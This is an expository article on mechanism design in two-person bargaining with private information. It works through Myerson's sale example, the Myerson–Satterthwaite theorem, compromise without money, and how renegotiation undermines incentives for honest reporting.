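# Ex-ante and ex-post efficiency in bargaining with private information when the parties can renegotiate

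## Types, mechanisms and the three moments at which efficiency is judged

In bargaining with private information, each party knows something about itself that the other can only guess at, such as the lowest price it would take or how badly it would fare if the talks broke down. Two bodies of theory deal with it. Bargaining theory, as John Nash formulated it in 1950, concerns how two parties should share the gains from an agreement. Mechanism design, which grew out of Leonid Hurwicz's work in the 1960s and early 1970s, concerns what any set of rules can achieve when the people applying them hold private information and use it for their own ends.

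The standard case is a sale. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) considers one seller, one possible buyer and one object. The object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and either 20 or 100 dollars to the buyer. Each trader knows only his or her own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Both could gain from a sale unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. But the price that both would accept depends on both values, and each trader knows only one. Myerson calls the type of trader who would trade at more prices "weak" (the seller at 0, the buyer at 100) and the type who would trade at fewer "strong" (the seller at 80, the buyer at 20).

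Suppose the two parties can agree on rules for their trade before either learns what the object is worth to them. They might judge the rules by the profit each expects at that point, or by whether the object ends up with whoever values it more once both values are known. The first test averages over everything that might happen, while the second applies to each case separately, so an agreement can pass one and fail the other. The central question is which test should count. It becomes pressing when the parties can renegotiate after the second test has revealed a missed sale.

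### Types, beliefs and mechanisms

A player's *type* is whatever the player privately knows about itself. In the sale, the type is a valuation. In van Damme and Lang (2024), *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, the type is the player's *outside option*, which is its payoff from the *disagreement outcome*, or what happens if the players reach no agreement. The two players choose from a finite list of possible agreements. Both know exactly what every agreement is worth to each of them, but neither knows the other's outside option. Van Damme and Lang have in mind players who know each other very well but lack information about each other's alternatives.

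In the sale, disagreement means that the seller keeps the object and both traders make zero profit. Two strong traders have nothing to gain from a deal, so disagreement is efficient for them. Van Damme and Lang rule out such cases by assuming it is common knowledge that some agreement would leave both players better off than no agreement.

Both players start from the same probabilities over pairs of types, the *common prior*, written f(t₁, t₂). After learning its own type tᵢ, a player updates these to a belief f(tⱼ | tᵢ) about the other's type. In the sale, each of the four pairs has probability one quarter, so a trader learns nothing about the other's value from its own, and the types are independent. Types can also be correlated. If two firms are competing for the same alternative partner, a firm with an attractive outside option has reason to think that its opponent's is unattractive.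 A prior has *full support* if it gives every pair of types positive probability.

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the players' reports of their types into an outcome or a lottery over outcomes. A mediator could take each player's report in confidence and then apply the rule. A natural rule for the sale is that the object changes hands whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's, at a price halfway between the two.

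Nothing obliges the players to report honestly. Write Uᵢ(μ, rᵢ | tᵢ) for what player i expects under mechanism μ if its type is tᵢ, it reports rᵢ, and the other player is honest:

Uᵢ(μ, rᵢ | tᵢ) = Σ f(tⱼ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(μ(rᵢ, tⱼ), tᵢ), summed over the other player's types tⱼ.

Here uᵢ is the player's utility from the outcome that the rule assigns to the two reports. Uᵢ(μ | tᵢ) denotes Uᵢ(μ, rᵢ | tᵢ) when the player reports its true type, so that rᵢ = tᵢ. The mechanism is *incentive compatible* if Uᵢ(μ | tᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(μ, rᵢ | tᵢ) for both players, every true type and every possible report. This means that neither player can gain by misreporting its type if the other reports honestly.

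Myerson shows that splitting the difference fails this test. A weak seller who reports his true value of 0 sells at 10 dollars to a strong buyer and at 50 to a weak one, for an expected profit of 30. If he claims a value of 80 instead, he loses the sale to the strong buyer but gets 90 dollars from the weak one, for an expected profit of 45, so he lies. The rule looks fair, but it would realise every worthwhile sale only if traders reported their values honestly.

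Hurwicz's original 1972 definition of incentive compatibility was stricter. It required honesty to be a player's best choice whatever the others reported, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize. The version above, now usual in bargaining theory, requires honesty to be best only on average over the other player's types. Because this is easier to satisfy, impossibility results that hold under it are stronger.

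A second condition is that players of every type are willing to take part. A mechanism is *individually rational* if, for every type tᵢ of each player i, Uᵢ(μ | tᵢ) is at least what that type would get from disagreement. A rule that the object always changes hands at 50 dollars is incentive compatible, because reports don't affect the outcome. But it is not individually rational, because a seller who values the object at 80 dollars, or a buyer who values it at 20, would lose 30 dollars and prefer disagreement. A rule that the players never trade satisfies both conditions but produces no gains from trade.

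Individual rationality must hold for every type, not just on average, because, as Van Damme and Lang explain, the players already know their types when bargaining starts and each can enforce disagreement alone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a mechanism for public goods that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published in 1979. It is incentive compatible and always yields an efficient decision, but some people would prefer to stay out once they know their own type, so it works only where participation is compulsory.

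### The revelation principle

People can bargain through offers and counter-offers, sealed bids, a go-between or many other procedures. The *revelation principle* makes it unnecessary to examine each one separately. It states that for any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, some incentive-compatible mechanism produces the same outcomes from honest reports. To see why, suppose that in an equilibrium of the original procedure a player of type t sends the message m(t), which can be a whole plan of offers and replies. Now suppose a mediator asks each player for its type and, on hearing "t", sends m(t) on the player's behalf. If a player of type t could gain by reporting t′, the same player could have gained in the original procedure by sending m(t′) instead of m(t). But m(t) was already a best reply, so honesty is an equilibrium.

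The split-the-difference rule illustrates the principle because traders can still use it even though it does not induce honesty. In one equilibrium, the seller always claims a value of 80 dollars and the buyer reports truthfully, so they trade at 90 dollars if the buyer's value is 100 and otherwise do not trade. A mediator could get the same result by ignoring the seller's report and having them trade at 90 dollars if and only if the buyer reports 100. Neither trader could then gain by lying.

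The principle has two limits. First, it guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists, but the players may end up in a different one. The split-the-difference rule has three equilibria, and in the third, each weak trader claims to be strong with probability 0.6 and many good sales fall through. Second, every bargaining procedure is equivalent to some incentive-compatible mechanism, so these mechanisms mark the outer bounds of what bargaining can achieve, but it is a further assumption that the players can carry out every such mechanism. For that, the outcome must stand once the mechanism has selected it, and players who can replace it by mutual consent may not be able to ensure this.

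### Six notions of efficiency

The traders' gains from the mechanism that sells at 90 dollars when the buyer reports 100 depend on which of three moments they are measured at. *Ex ante*, before either trader knows any value, the seller expects a profit of 25 dollars and the buyer one of 5. At the *interim* stage, each trader knows only his or her own value. A seller at 0 expects 45 dollars and a seller at 80 expects 5, while a buyer at 100 is sure of 10 dollars and a buyer at 20 gets nothing. *Ex post*, when both know both values, there are four cases. In one, with the seller at 0 and the buyer at 20, the seller keeps the object although it is worth 20 dollars more to the buyer.

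Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, crossed these three moments with a second distinction, which concerns the alternatives that a mechanism has to beat. The classical standard admits every mechanism as a competitor, as if honest reports came free. Incentive efficiency admits only incentive-compatible ones, on the view that it is no fault in a mechanism to fall short of something nobody could put into practice. Three moments and two standards make six notions. (The "durable" of the title describes a mechanism that players who know their own types would never unanimously vote to replace.)

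| Moment of judgement | Classical efficiency | Incentive efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante: nobody knows any type | No mechanism at all gives one player a higher expected utility and the other at least as much | No incentive-compatible mechanism gives one player a higher expected utility and the other at least as much |
| Interim: each player knows only its own type | No mechanism at all is better for some type of some player and at least as good for every other type of both | No incentive-compatible mechanism is better for some type of some player and at least as good for every other type of both |
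| Ex post: both players know both types | No mechanism at all is better for some player at some pair of types and at least as good for both players at every pair | No incentive-compatible mechanism is better for some player at some pair of types and at least as good for both players at every pair |

Other classifications exist. Hahn and Yannelis, in *Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies*, keep the three moments and add a further question, namely how far the parties pool what they know when they reallocate goods. For two bargainers the table is enough, and the argument about renegotiation draws on three of its cells. In symbols, with Uᵢ(μ) for player i's expected utility before it knows its type:

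- A mechanism μ is *ex-ante incentive efficient* if it is incentive compatible and there is no incentive-compatible ν with Uᵢ(ν) ≥ Uᵢ(μ) for both players and a strict inequality for at least one.
- It is *interim incentive efficient* if it is incentive compatible and there is no incentive-compatible ν with Uᵢ(ν | tᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(μ | tᵢ) for every type of both players and a strict inequality for at least one type.
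- It is *ex-post efficient* if, at every pair of types, no outcome or lottery over outcomes gives both players at least as much as μ does and one of them more.

The last of these is the classical notion. The standard changes because once both players know both types, they have nothing left to report, so no incentive constraint limits what they can do next. All that matters then is whether a better outcome is available to them. Before that point, any plan they make still depends on reports, so there is no point in comparing it with plans that work only if the players report honestly even when they would gain by lying.

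Definitions vary slightly between writers. When players can walk away, mechanisms are usually compared only with others that are both incentive compatible and individually rational; Myerson, for example, includes participation among the constraints. Van Damme and Lang call a mechanism efficient if its outcome is efficient with probability one, and "strongly efficient" if its outcome is efficient at every pair of types, which is Holmström and Myerson's classical ex-post notion. Their two notions coincide when the prior has full support.

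Within either column of the table, efficiency at an earlier moment implies efficiency at a later one. Take a mechanism μ that is ex-ante incentive efficient, and suppose it were not interim incentive efficient. Then some other incentive-compatible mechanism ν would give every type of both players at least as much and some type strictly more. But a player's ex-ante utility is just the average of its interim utilities, weighted by the probability of each type:

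Uᵢ(μ) = Σ fᵢ(tᵢ) · Uᵢ(μ | tᵢ), summed over the player's own types tᵢ.

An average rises if none of its terms falls and one with positive weight rises, so ν would also beat μ ex ante, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for the classical standard, where ν can be any mechanism. It also carries over from the interim to the ex-post stage, because interim utility is itself an average over the other player's types.

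A mechanism can be interim efficient without being ex-ante efficient. Suppose a player has two equally likely types and there are two mechanisms, between which the other player is indifferent whatever its type. The first gives the player 10 whichever type it is, and the second gives 30 to one type and nothing to the other. Before learning its type, the player prefers the second, which gives it 15 on average. At the interim stage neither mechanism is better than the other, because one type would lose by moving from the first to the second, and the other type's gain cannot make up for that loss.

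Ex-ante and interim efficiency also differ in the weights economists use to compute efficient mechanisms. A lottery between two incentive-compatible mechanisms is itself incentive compatible, so the achievable combinations of expected utilities form a convex set, and every efficient mechanism maximises some weighted sum of utilities over that set. Ex-ante efficiency uses one weight per player, while interim efficiency allows a separate weight for each type of each player. The ex-ante case is therefore a special case of the interim one, with the weights on a player's types proportional to their probabilities. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) traces the interim efficient frontier for a buyer and a seller by maximising welfare under all possible weights on types, subject to incentive compatibility and individual rationality.

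### Ex-post efficient, and worse for everyone in advance

Within each column of the table, each kind of efficiency implies the one below it. Ex-post efficiency and ex-ante incentive efficiency are in different columns and different rows, and neither implies the other.

Van Damme and Lang show one half of this with a small example. Two players have three possible agreements. The first is player 1's favourite, worth 1 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. The second is player 2's favourite, with the payoffs reversed. The third is a compromise worth 0.7 to each. Each player is strong or weak with equal probability, independently of the other, and the type affects only what the player would get from disagreement. Any figures up to one half will do for that, say 0.4 for a strong player and 0.2 for a weak one. Now let the mechanism select player 1's favourite when the two reports match and player 2's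 favourite when they differ. The payoffs, player 1's first, are these:

| | Player 2 reports strong | Player 2 reports weak |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 reports strong | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 reports weak | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Honest reporting is an equilibrium. Whatever a player reports, the other's honest report is equally likely to match it or not, so every report gives a half chance of 1 and a half chance of 0, and lying gains nothing. Every type also prefers taking part to walking away, because taking part is worth 0.5 on average and disagreement is worth at most 0.4.

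The mechanism is also ex-post efficient. In each of the four cells, one player has a payoff of 1, the most that player could get, and any other agreement would reduce it. If the players tried to renegotiate after hearing the result, the winner would reject the compromise and the loser would have nothing to offer in return, so the outcome would stay the same.

Yet before the reports each player expects only 0.5, and a mechanism that always selects the compromise would give each of them 0.7. That mechanism is incentive compatible because it ignores the reports, so both players prefer it ex ante. They still prefer it at the interim stage, because players learn nothing from their own type about whether the reports will match, and all four types still expect 0.5. The ex-post efficient mechanism is therefore neither ex-ante nor interim incentive efficient.

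The loss arises because the mechanism uses the reports as a coin toss between two extreme agreements. Each extreme is efficient on its own, but an even gamble between them is worth 0.5 to each player, well below the fixed compromise. Incentives do not cause this loss, because the compromise needs no information from the players. The mechanism therefore fails the classical ex-ante standard as well as the other. A test that takes the cases one at a time cannot detect the loss, because it comes from the spread across cases.

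The possible size of such a loss depends on the shape of the Pareto frontier, the set of payoff pairs from which neither player can gain without a loss to the other. In the example, the frontier bends outward at the compromise. Without the compromise, the frontier is the straight line between the two favourites, along which the players' payoffs add up to 1. An ex-post efficient mechanism then yields a total of 1 in every case, and no mechanism can yield more, so none can improve on it for both players ex ante. Van Damme and Lang prove that every ex-post efficient mechanism in their model is ex-ante incentive efficient when the frontier is linear and the prior has full support.

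They also prove that, whatever the frontier's shape, full support ensures that at least one mechanism is individually rational, ex-post efficient and ex-ante incentive efficient. The mechanism they construct selects the same point on the frontier whatever the players report, and even the strongest type of each player would accept that point. Because the set of possible payoffs is convex, the point maximizes some positively weighted sum of the two players' payoffs, so no other mechanism can have a higher weighted sum on average. In the example, the fixed compromise is such a mechanism.

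That construction requires an agreement that is better than disagreement for every pair of types, and a buyer and a seller may not have one. The converse failure also occurs in their case. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) restates Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that, in general, no incentive-compatible and individually rational mechanism can bring about every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. Even a mechanism with the highest feasible expected gains, which is ex-ante incentive efficient, can therefore fall short of ex-post efficiency.

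## Why the best mechanism available in advance leaves gains unrealised

In Myerson's sale, the seller's value is 0 or 80 dollars and the buyer's is 20 or 100, and all four combinations are equally likely. A sale produces a gain of 100 dollars when both traders are weak and 20 dollars when only one of them is. Completing every worthwhile sale would therefore produce an average gain of (100 + 20 + 20)/4 = 35 dollars. Splitting the difference would achieve this if the traders were honest, but weak traders gain by claiming to be strong. To get honest reports, a mediator has to change the chances of a sale, because changing the prices alone is not enough.

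### The best feasible rule in Myerson's example

Myerson looks at rules that treat the two traders alike. Two weak traders always trade at 50 dollars, and two strong traders never trade. If exactly one trader is weak, they trade with probability q, and the weak trader makes a profit of y dollars when they do. This leaves only q and y to choose.

| | Buyer reports 20 (strong) | Buyer reports 100 (weak) |
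|---|---|---|
| Seller reports 80 (strong) | No sale | Sale with probability q, at 100 − y |
| Seller reports 0 (weak) | Sale with probability q, at y | Certain sale, at 50 |

Splitting the difference is the case q = 1 and y = 10.

A strong trader who pretended to be weak would only end up trading at a loss, so the temptation to lie affects weak traders alone. Suppose the buyer is honest. A weak seller who reports truthfully expects ½qy from strong buyers and ½ · 50 from weak ones. If he claims to be strong, he loses the strong buyers and sells to weak ones with probability q at 100 − y. Honesty is a best reply if

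½qy + 25 ≥ ½q(100 − y), which simplifies to q ≤ 25/(50 − y).

The weak buyer's calculation is the mirror image and gives the same limit.

With y = 10, q can be at most 0.625, so the prices from splitting the difference would be compatible with honesty only if more than a third of the sales between a weak and a strong trader fell through. Raising y raises this limit, because it rewards traders who admit to being weak and reduces what a liar can get. At y = 25 the limit reaches 1 and every worthwhile sale could go ahead, but a buyer who values the object at 20 dollars would have to pay 25 and would rather walk away. Strong traders take part only if y ≤ 20, so the mediator can do no better than y = 20 and q = 25/30 = 5/6.

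Under this rule, a weak trader expects 33.33 dollars whether they are honest or lie. Exactly one trader is weak half of the time, and the sale then fails with probability 1/6, so the overall probability of losing a worthwhile sale is 1/12. Before learning their types, the traders expect 16.67 dollars each, or 33.33 together, compared with 35 under full efficiency.

Myerson also considers asymmetric rules, which can set a different price and probability for each of the four cases. None gives both traders a higher expected profit or misses worthwhile sales less often. The q = 5/6 mechanism is therefore ex-ante incentive efficient, although it leaves strong traders with no profit. It is not ex-post efficient, and whenever a sale fails after one trader has reported being weak, both have a reason to renegotiate.

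The mechanism also depends on the traders reporting in confidence. Suppose a weak seller learned, before making his own report, that the buyer had reported being weak. He would then get 50 dollars by reporting honestly, but 5/6 × 80, or about 67 dollars, by claiming to be strong.

### How a lost sale keeps weak traders honest

A lower chance of trade hurts liars more than honest traders. When y = 20 and q = 1, every worthwhile sale goes ahead, but a weak seller expects 35 dollars from honesty and 40 from lying. Reducing q by one tenth costs an honest weak seller one dollar on average, because the only sale at risk is to a strong buyer, on which he makes 20 dollars. It costs a weak seller who claims to be strong four dollars, because he risks a sale at 80. The advantage of lying therefore shrinks by three dollars for each tenth and disappears when q has fallen by a sixth.

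A strong seller loses nothing from the lower probability of sale, q, because he makes no profit from a sale at 80 dollars. The risk of no sale therefore matters less to him than to a weak seller who imitates him, and this difference allows the mechanism to distinguish them.

The same conclusion follows from adding up the profits that traders need to stay honest. Under any rule, a weak seller can copy a strong one and get the strong seller's profit plus 80 dollars for every sale, because giving up the object costs him 80 dollars less. If strong sellers sell to every weak buyer, they sell half of the time, so a weak seller must expect at least 40 dollars to stay honest. The same is true of a weak buyer. Each trader is weak half of the time, so these profits, called *information rents*, come to at least 20 + 20 = 40 dollars on average, but the sales generate only 35 dollars.

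Lowering q closes this gap. The average gain from trade is 25 + 10q and the average rent is 40q, so a cut in q reduces the rents four times as fast as the gains. The rents equal the gains at q = 5/6. When q is higher, strong traders can't be made to pay the difference, because they are free to walk away.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that the same shortfall arises in a large class of sales. In their model, the seller's value lies in an interval [a₁, b₁] and the buyer's in an interval [a₂, b₂]. The values are independent, and each has positive probability density throughout its interval. The traders are risk-neutral, and no outsider contributes money. If the interiors of the two intervals overlap, no incentive-compatible and individually rational mechanism is ex-post efficient.

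The freedom to stay out is essential to this result, since the compulsory mechanism of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet needs no subsidy.

The proof begins with what honesty requires. A seller with value v could imitate a seller whose value is slightly higher, v + ε. He would get that seller's profit plus ε for each sale. To remove the temptation, the mechanism must give him at least that much by honest means. Adding up these small steps from the highest value downwards gives the seller's expected profit, and a similar sum gives the buyer's:

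U₁(v₁) = U₁(b₁) + ∫ p₁(t) dt, integrated from v₁ to b₁

U₂(v₂) = U₂(a₂) + ∫ p₂(t) dt, integrated from a₂ to v₂

Here p₁(t) is the probability that a seller with value t sells, and p₂(t) is the probability that a buyer with value t buys. The integrals are the information rents.

Ex-post efficiency then determines both probabilities. A seller with value t must sell whenever the buyer's value is higher, which has probability 1 − F₂(t), where F₂ is the distribution function of the buyer's value. A buyer with value t must buy with probability F₁(t). The designer can now choose only the profits of the two least eager types, the seller at b₁ and the buyer at a₂. Since the traders' profits must add up to the gains from trade, Myerson and Satterthwaite obtain

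U₁(b₁) + U₂(a₂) = − ∫ (1 − F₂(t)) F₁(t) dt, integrated from a₂ to b₁.

If the intervals overlap, the right-hand side is negative, so at least one of the two types would lose by taking part. The mechanism is therefore not individually rational. The integral is the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible.

Suppose both values lie in the same interval and a broker can cover any losses from trade. Whenever the buyer's reported value is higher than the seller's, the broker charges the buyer the seller's value and pays the seller the buyer's value. Neither trader's report affects the price he or she faces, so neither can gain by lying, and every worthwhile sale takes place. But each trader receives the whole gain from the sale, so together they receive twice what it produces, and the broker must cover the difference. Any mechanism that induces honesty and completes every worthwhile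 sale needs at least as large a subsidy on average, because the least eager types already make zero profit and the formulas above determine the rents of all the others.

### The uniform case

The size of the loss depends on how the values are distributed. Myerson and Satterthwaite work out the case in which the buyer's and seller's values are both uniform between 0 and 1. Efficient trade would yield expected gains of 1/6 but require a subsidy of the same size.

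Without a subsidy, a mechanism can secure honest reports and voluntary participation only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2 on average among the sales that take place. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average gap would be only 1/3, so some of these sales must be ruled out. The best mechanism rules out those with the smallest gaps, transferring the object only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The remaining gaps run from 1/4 to 1 and average exactly 1/2.

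Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, describes the constraint as a kind of budget, from which the designer tries to get the largest gains per unit of incentive cost. In the uniform case, a sale with gap d contributes 2d − 1 to this budget, so a sale with a gap of 0.8 adds 0.6. A sale with a gap of 0.4 uses up 0.2 and yields a gain of 0.4, while one with a gap of 0.1 uses up 0.8 and yields only 0.1, so it makes sense to drop the sale with the 0.1 gap first.

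For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite give a general rule, which holds under a regularity condition that many common distributions satisfy. The object changes hands if

v₂ − α(1 − F₂(v₂))/f₂(v₂) ≥ v₁ + αF₁(v₁)/f₁(v₁),

where f₁ and f₂ are the densities. The rule marks down the buyer's value and marks up the seller's to account for the rents that a sale obliges the mechanism to pay to other types. With α = 0 there is no adjustment and trade is efficient. The best mechanism uses the smallest α that balances the budget, which is 1/3 in the uniform case.

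Under the resulting rule, trade takes place with probability 9/32 and produces expected gains of 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. The buyer values the object more than the seller does half of the time, so the mechanism misses a worthwhile sale with probability 1/2 − 9/32 = 7/32. That is nearly 44% of worthwhile sales. The share of gains lost is much smaller because the missed sales would have gained only about 0.12 each on average, compared with 0.5 for the sales that happen.

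Traders can reach this result without a mediator. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a double auction in which the seller and the buyer each name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium the seller asks for ⅔v₁ + ¼ and the buyer offers ⅔v₂ + 1/12, so they trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This equilibrium does as well as any mechanism can, even though both traders shade their prices. Crawford points out that this is a coincidence of the uniform case. Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams showed in 1989 that for most other distributions the equilibria of the double auction fall short of the best mechanism.

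All these limits apply to traders in equilibrium, whose beliefs about each other's behaviour are correct. Crawford studies the double auction when people reason only a step or two ahead, as they often do in experiments with unfamiliar games. A "level-1" trader expects the other side to name a price at random. Two such traders bargain too aggressively and trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2, which happens with probability 1/8. A "level-2" trader expects to face a level-1 trader and so makes more generous offers. Two of these need a gap of only 1/6 and trade with probability 25/72, or about 35%, compared with 28% in equilibrium. Traders who are mistakenly pessimistic about each other can therefore exceed the theorem's limit, but a mechanism that relied on this would stop working once they learned from experience.

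### When efficient trade is possible

Reversing the ownership in Myerson's example removes the conflict. Suppose the owner values the object at 20 or 100 dollars, and the possible buyer values it at 0 or 80. A sale is worthwhile only when the owner's value is 20 and the buyer's is 80. A mediator can propose a price of 50 dollars, which both will accept in exactly that case. In the original example, no single price could work for every worthwhile sale, because a strong seller needs at least 80 dollars and a strong buyer will pay at most 20. The price therefore had to depend on the traders' reports, which gave them a reason to lie.

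Myerson relates this to Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that, without transaction costs, free trade would put resources to their best use whoever owned them at first. In the example, the same two people with the same possible values can achieve this under one initial allocation of ownership but not the other. Myerson therefore treats incentive constraints as a source of transaction costs.

Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar example to show why their theorem needs positive density. Let the seller's value be 1 or 4 and the buyer's 0 or 3, with each value equally likely. The ranges overlap, but a fixed price of 2 brings about the only worthwhile sale. If values throughout both ranges have even a small positive density, the theorem applies and full efficiency is impossible. The loss can still be small, because a fixed price of 2 would miss very few worthwhile sales if nearly all the probability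 stayed at the endpoints.

Less private information can help for the same reason. In an example from *Information structures in bilateral trade* (2023), the values are again uniform between 0 and 1, but the buyer learns only whether her value is above 1/3, and the seller only whether his is below 2/3. When both conditions hold, her value averages 2/3 and his averages 1/3, so both would accept a price of 1/2. This happens with probability 4/9 and gives expected gains of 4/27, or 88.9% of what perfect efficiency would yield. The best mechanism for traders who know their own values exactly achieves 84%. The coarse information leads to some sales in which the seller values the good more than the buyer does, but it also reduces the rents needed to induce honest reports.

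Efficient trade is also possible if the two parties' ranges of values don't overlap, so that everyone knows a sale is worthwhile. *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) studies a case in which one party's value lies between 0 and 1 and the other's between θ and θ + 1. If θ is greater than 1 and the first party owns the object, both parties will always accept a sale at any fixed price between 1 and θ.

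But a party with enough bargaining power may not settle for such a price. Suppose the values are uniform, θ is 1.5, and the seller can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller who values the object at 1 would ask for 1.75 and lose a quarter of the possible buyers, even though every buyer values the object at 1.5 or more. Such a seller would ask for a price that every buyer will accept only once θ reaches 2. Loertscher and Marx represent bargaining power by the weight the mechanism gives to each party's expected payoff. At θ = 1.5, efficiency requires both weights to be between one third and two thirds. From θ = 2 upwards, trade is efficient whatever the weights and whoever owns the object. They suggest that negotiations between hospitals and insurers may come close to this case, but that those in some retail and media markets, where talks break down, do not.

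When the ranges overlap, sharing ownership from the start can help. Loertscher and Marx recall a 1987 result of Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer about two partners who each own part of an asset. If their values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the asset can go to whoever values it more as long as each partner starts with between 21% and 79% of it. A sole owner knows that he will be the seller, so he gains by exaggerating his value. A partner may end up buying instead, in which case exaggerating raises the price he pays, so he has less reason to do it. With equal shares, the partners can each name a price, and the higher bidder buys the other's half at the midpoint. A partner whose value is 1/2 benefits least, but still expects to gain 1/24.

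Other exceptions come from changing the traders' preferences or adding more traders. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on how much they value the object. With empirically grounded figures for risk aversion, this is possible even when the parties have substantial private information. The paper also reviews earlier results showing that trade approaches efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. The 1983 result still holds for two risk-neutral traders with overlapping ranges of possible values and a sole owner.

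### Compromise without money

Many disputes do not involve a price. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, imagine two partners choosing a restaurant. One prefers Italian to English and English to Chinese, and the other has the opposite ranking. Both know these rankings, but neither knows how much the other likes the English restaurant, which is the compromise. Each partner gets utility 1 from the favourite and 0 from the least-liked option. The compromise is worth t₁ to one partner and t₂ to the other, and these values are private, independent and between 0 and 1.

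If both partners count equally, they maximise the sum of their utilities by choosing the compromise whenever t₁ + t₂ is greater than 1, because either favourite gives a sum of exactly 1. But a partner who wants their own favourite restaurant has reason to understate the value of the compromise.

The partners can't pay each other to be honest, but a mechanism can adjust the probability of each outcome instead. A partner who reports a higher value for the compromise gets it more often but gets their favourite less often. To make honesty optimal for the first partner, the mechanism could give that partner's favourite a probability of 1 − t₂ whenever it doesn't select the compromise. The first partner would then prefer the compromise exactly when t₁ is greater than 1 − t₂, which is also when the compromise maximises the sum of the partners' payoffs. To make honesty optimal for the second partner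 in the same way, the mechanism would need to give the second partner's favourite a probability of 1 − t₁.

These two probabilities add up to 2 − t₁ − t₂, which is more than 1, and so impossible, whenever the compromise is the wrong choice. Börgers and Postl show that any incentive-compatible rule that always made the right choice would need the same probabilities on average, so no such rule exists. Total probability is limited here as money is in the sale, where the traders can't fund the payments needed for honest reporting. The result holds even if the partners can't walk away.

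The best feasible rule is hard to derive, so Börgers and Postl computed it for 80 possible types of each partner. With uniform types and equal weights, it almost always gives the same outcome as the ideal rule. The two differ mainly when one partner likes the compromise very little, and the best feasible rule never selects the compromise if either partner's value for it is 11/160 (about 0.07) or less. The loss is about 0.015% of total utility. Across 100 type distributions, it was always below 0.025%.

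For comparison, the loss is 2.23% in a similar problem about paying for a public good, where people may refuse to take part but face no limit on what they can pay. The loss arises because the best rule requires t₁ + t₂ to be at least 1.25.

All these percentages look small partly because they include utility that was never at stake. Choosing one partner's favourite always gives a total of 1, and with uniform types the ideal use of the compromise adds only 1/6 on average. The best rule for the restaurant problem loses about 0.1% of that 1/6, while the public-good rule loses about 16%, the same share as in the uniform sale. Most of the inefficiency in these cases therefore comes from the right to refuse, and private information alone causes very little.

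That conclusion depends on the partners having equal weight. If one has more weight, the ideal rule never chooses the other's favourite restaurant, so it cannot reward the other for honesty. The best feasible rule must sometimes choose that restaurant anyway. As the weights become more unequal, the loss rises to as much as 5% of total utility, then falls as the compromise matters less.

Börgers and Postl's ideal rule maximises a weighted sum of utilities, which is a stricter standard than ex-post efficiency. A rule that always chose the first partner's favourite would be ex-post efficient, since any change would make that partner worse off, and it would give nobody a reason to lie. Postl (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Compromises*, shows that if honesty must be each partner's best choice whatever the other reports, only dictatorial rules such as this one are ex-post efficient.

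The middle option is no sale in the sale problem and the compromise in the restaurant problem. In both, the parties don't know in advance whether it is efficient. Van Damme and Lang remove this uncertainty in *Efficiency, durability and ordinality in 2-person bargaining with incomplete information* (2022) by treating the middle option as the disagreement outcome and assuming, as in their 2024 paper, that both players know it is inefficient. Efficient mechanisms are then easy to find, and the parties have to decide whether to insist on one.

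## The argument that bargainers who can renegotiate need ex-post efficiency

Van Damme and Lang argue that an inefficient mechanism is unstable if the parties are free to renegotiate. Their argument has four premises:

- The parties have no *commitment*, meaning that they cannot bind themselves not to renegotiate.
- Once the mechanism has selected an outcome, both know enough to see that another outcome would be better for both.
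- Renegotiation costs little and leads them to such an outcome.
- Both foresee this when they choose the mechanism.

The conclusion is that players who can renegotiate will not accept a mechanism that can produce an inefficient outcome. Van Damme and Lang write only that the players "might" refuse such a mechanism, and they allow that inefficiency may do no harm if the players can commit never to renegotiate.

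A party might refuse a mechanism because it could be renegotiated later. The prospect of renegotiation does harm when the parties decide what to report, even though both must consent to renegotiate and so both gain when they do.

### How reopening lost sales rewards lying

In the best mechanism for Myerson's sale, one in six sales between a weak and a strong trader fails, and a weak seller expects 33.33 dollars whether honest or lying. Suppose that both reports become public, and that the traders renegotiate and split the difference whenever the reports show that a worthwhile sale has failed. A weak seller and a strong buyer then trade at 10 dollars, and a strong seller and a weak buyer at 90.

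This does little for an honest weak seller. He still gets 50 dollars from a weak buyer, and he now sells to a strong buyer at 20 dollars with probability 5/6 and at 10 with probability 1/6. His expected profit is

½ · 50 + ½ · (5/6 · 20 + 1/6 · 10) ≈ 34.17.

If he claims to be strong, he sells only to weak buyers, but those sales now always go through:

½ · (5/6 · 80 + 1/6 · 90) ≈ 40.83.

Renegotiation raises the payoff from honesty by 0.83 dollars and from lying by 7.50 dollars. A seller who lied used to lose 80 dollars when the sale failed, but now he can renegotiate and sell for 90 dollars.

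The mediator cannot fix this by changing the probability of sale, q. Without renegotiation, a weak seller's advantage from lying is 30q − 25 dollars, so lowering q would discourage lying. With renegotiation at the midpoint, the advantage is 15 − 10q dollars, which rises as q falls. It is still 5 dollars at q = 1, when there is nothing to renegotiate.

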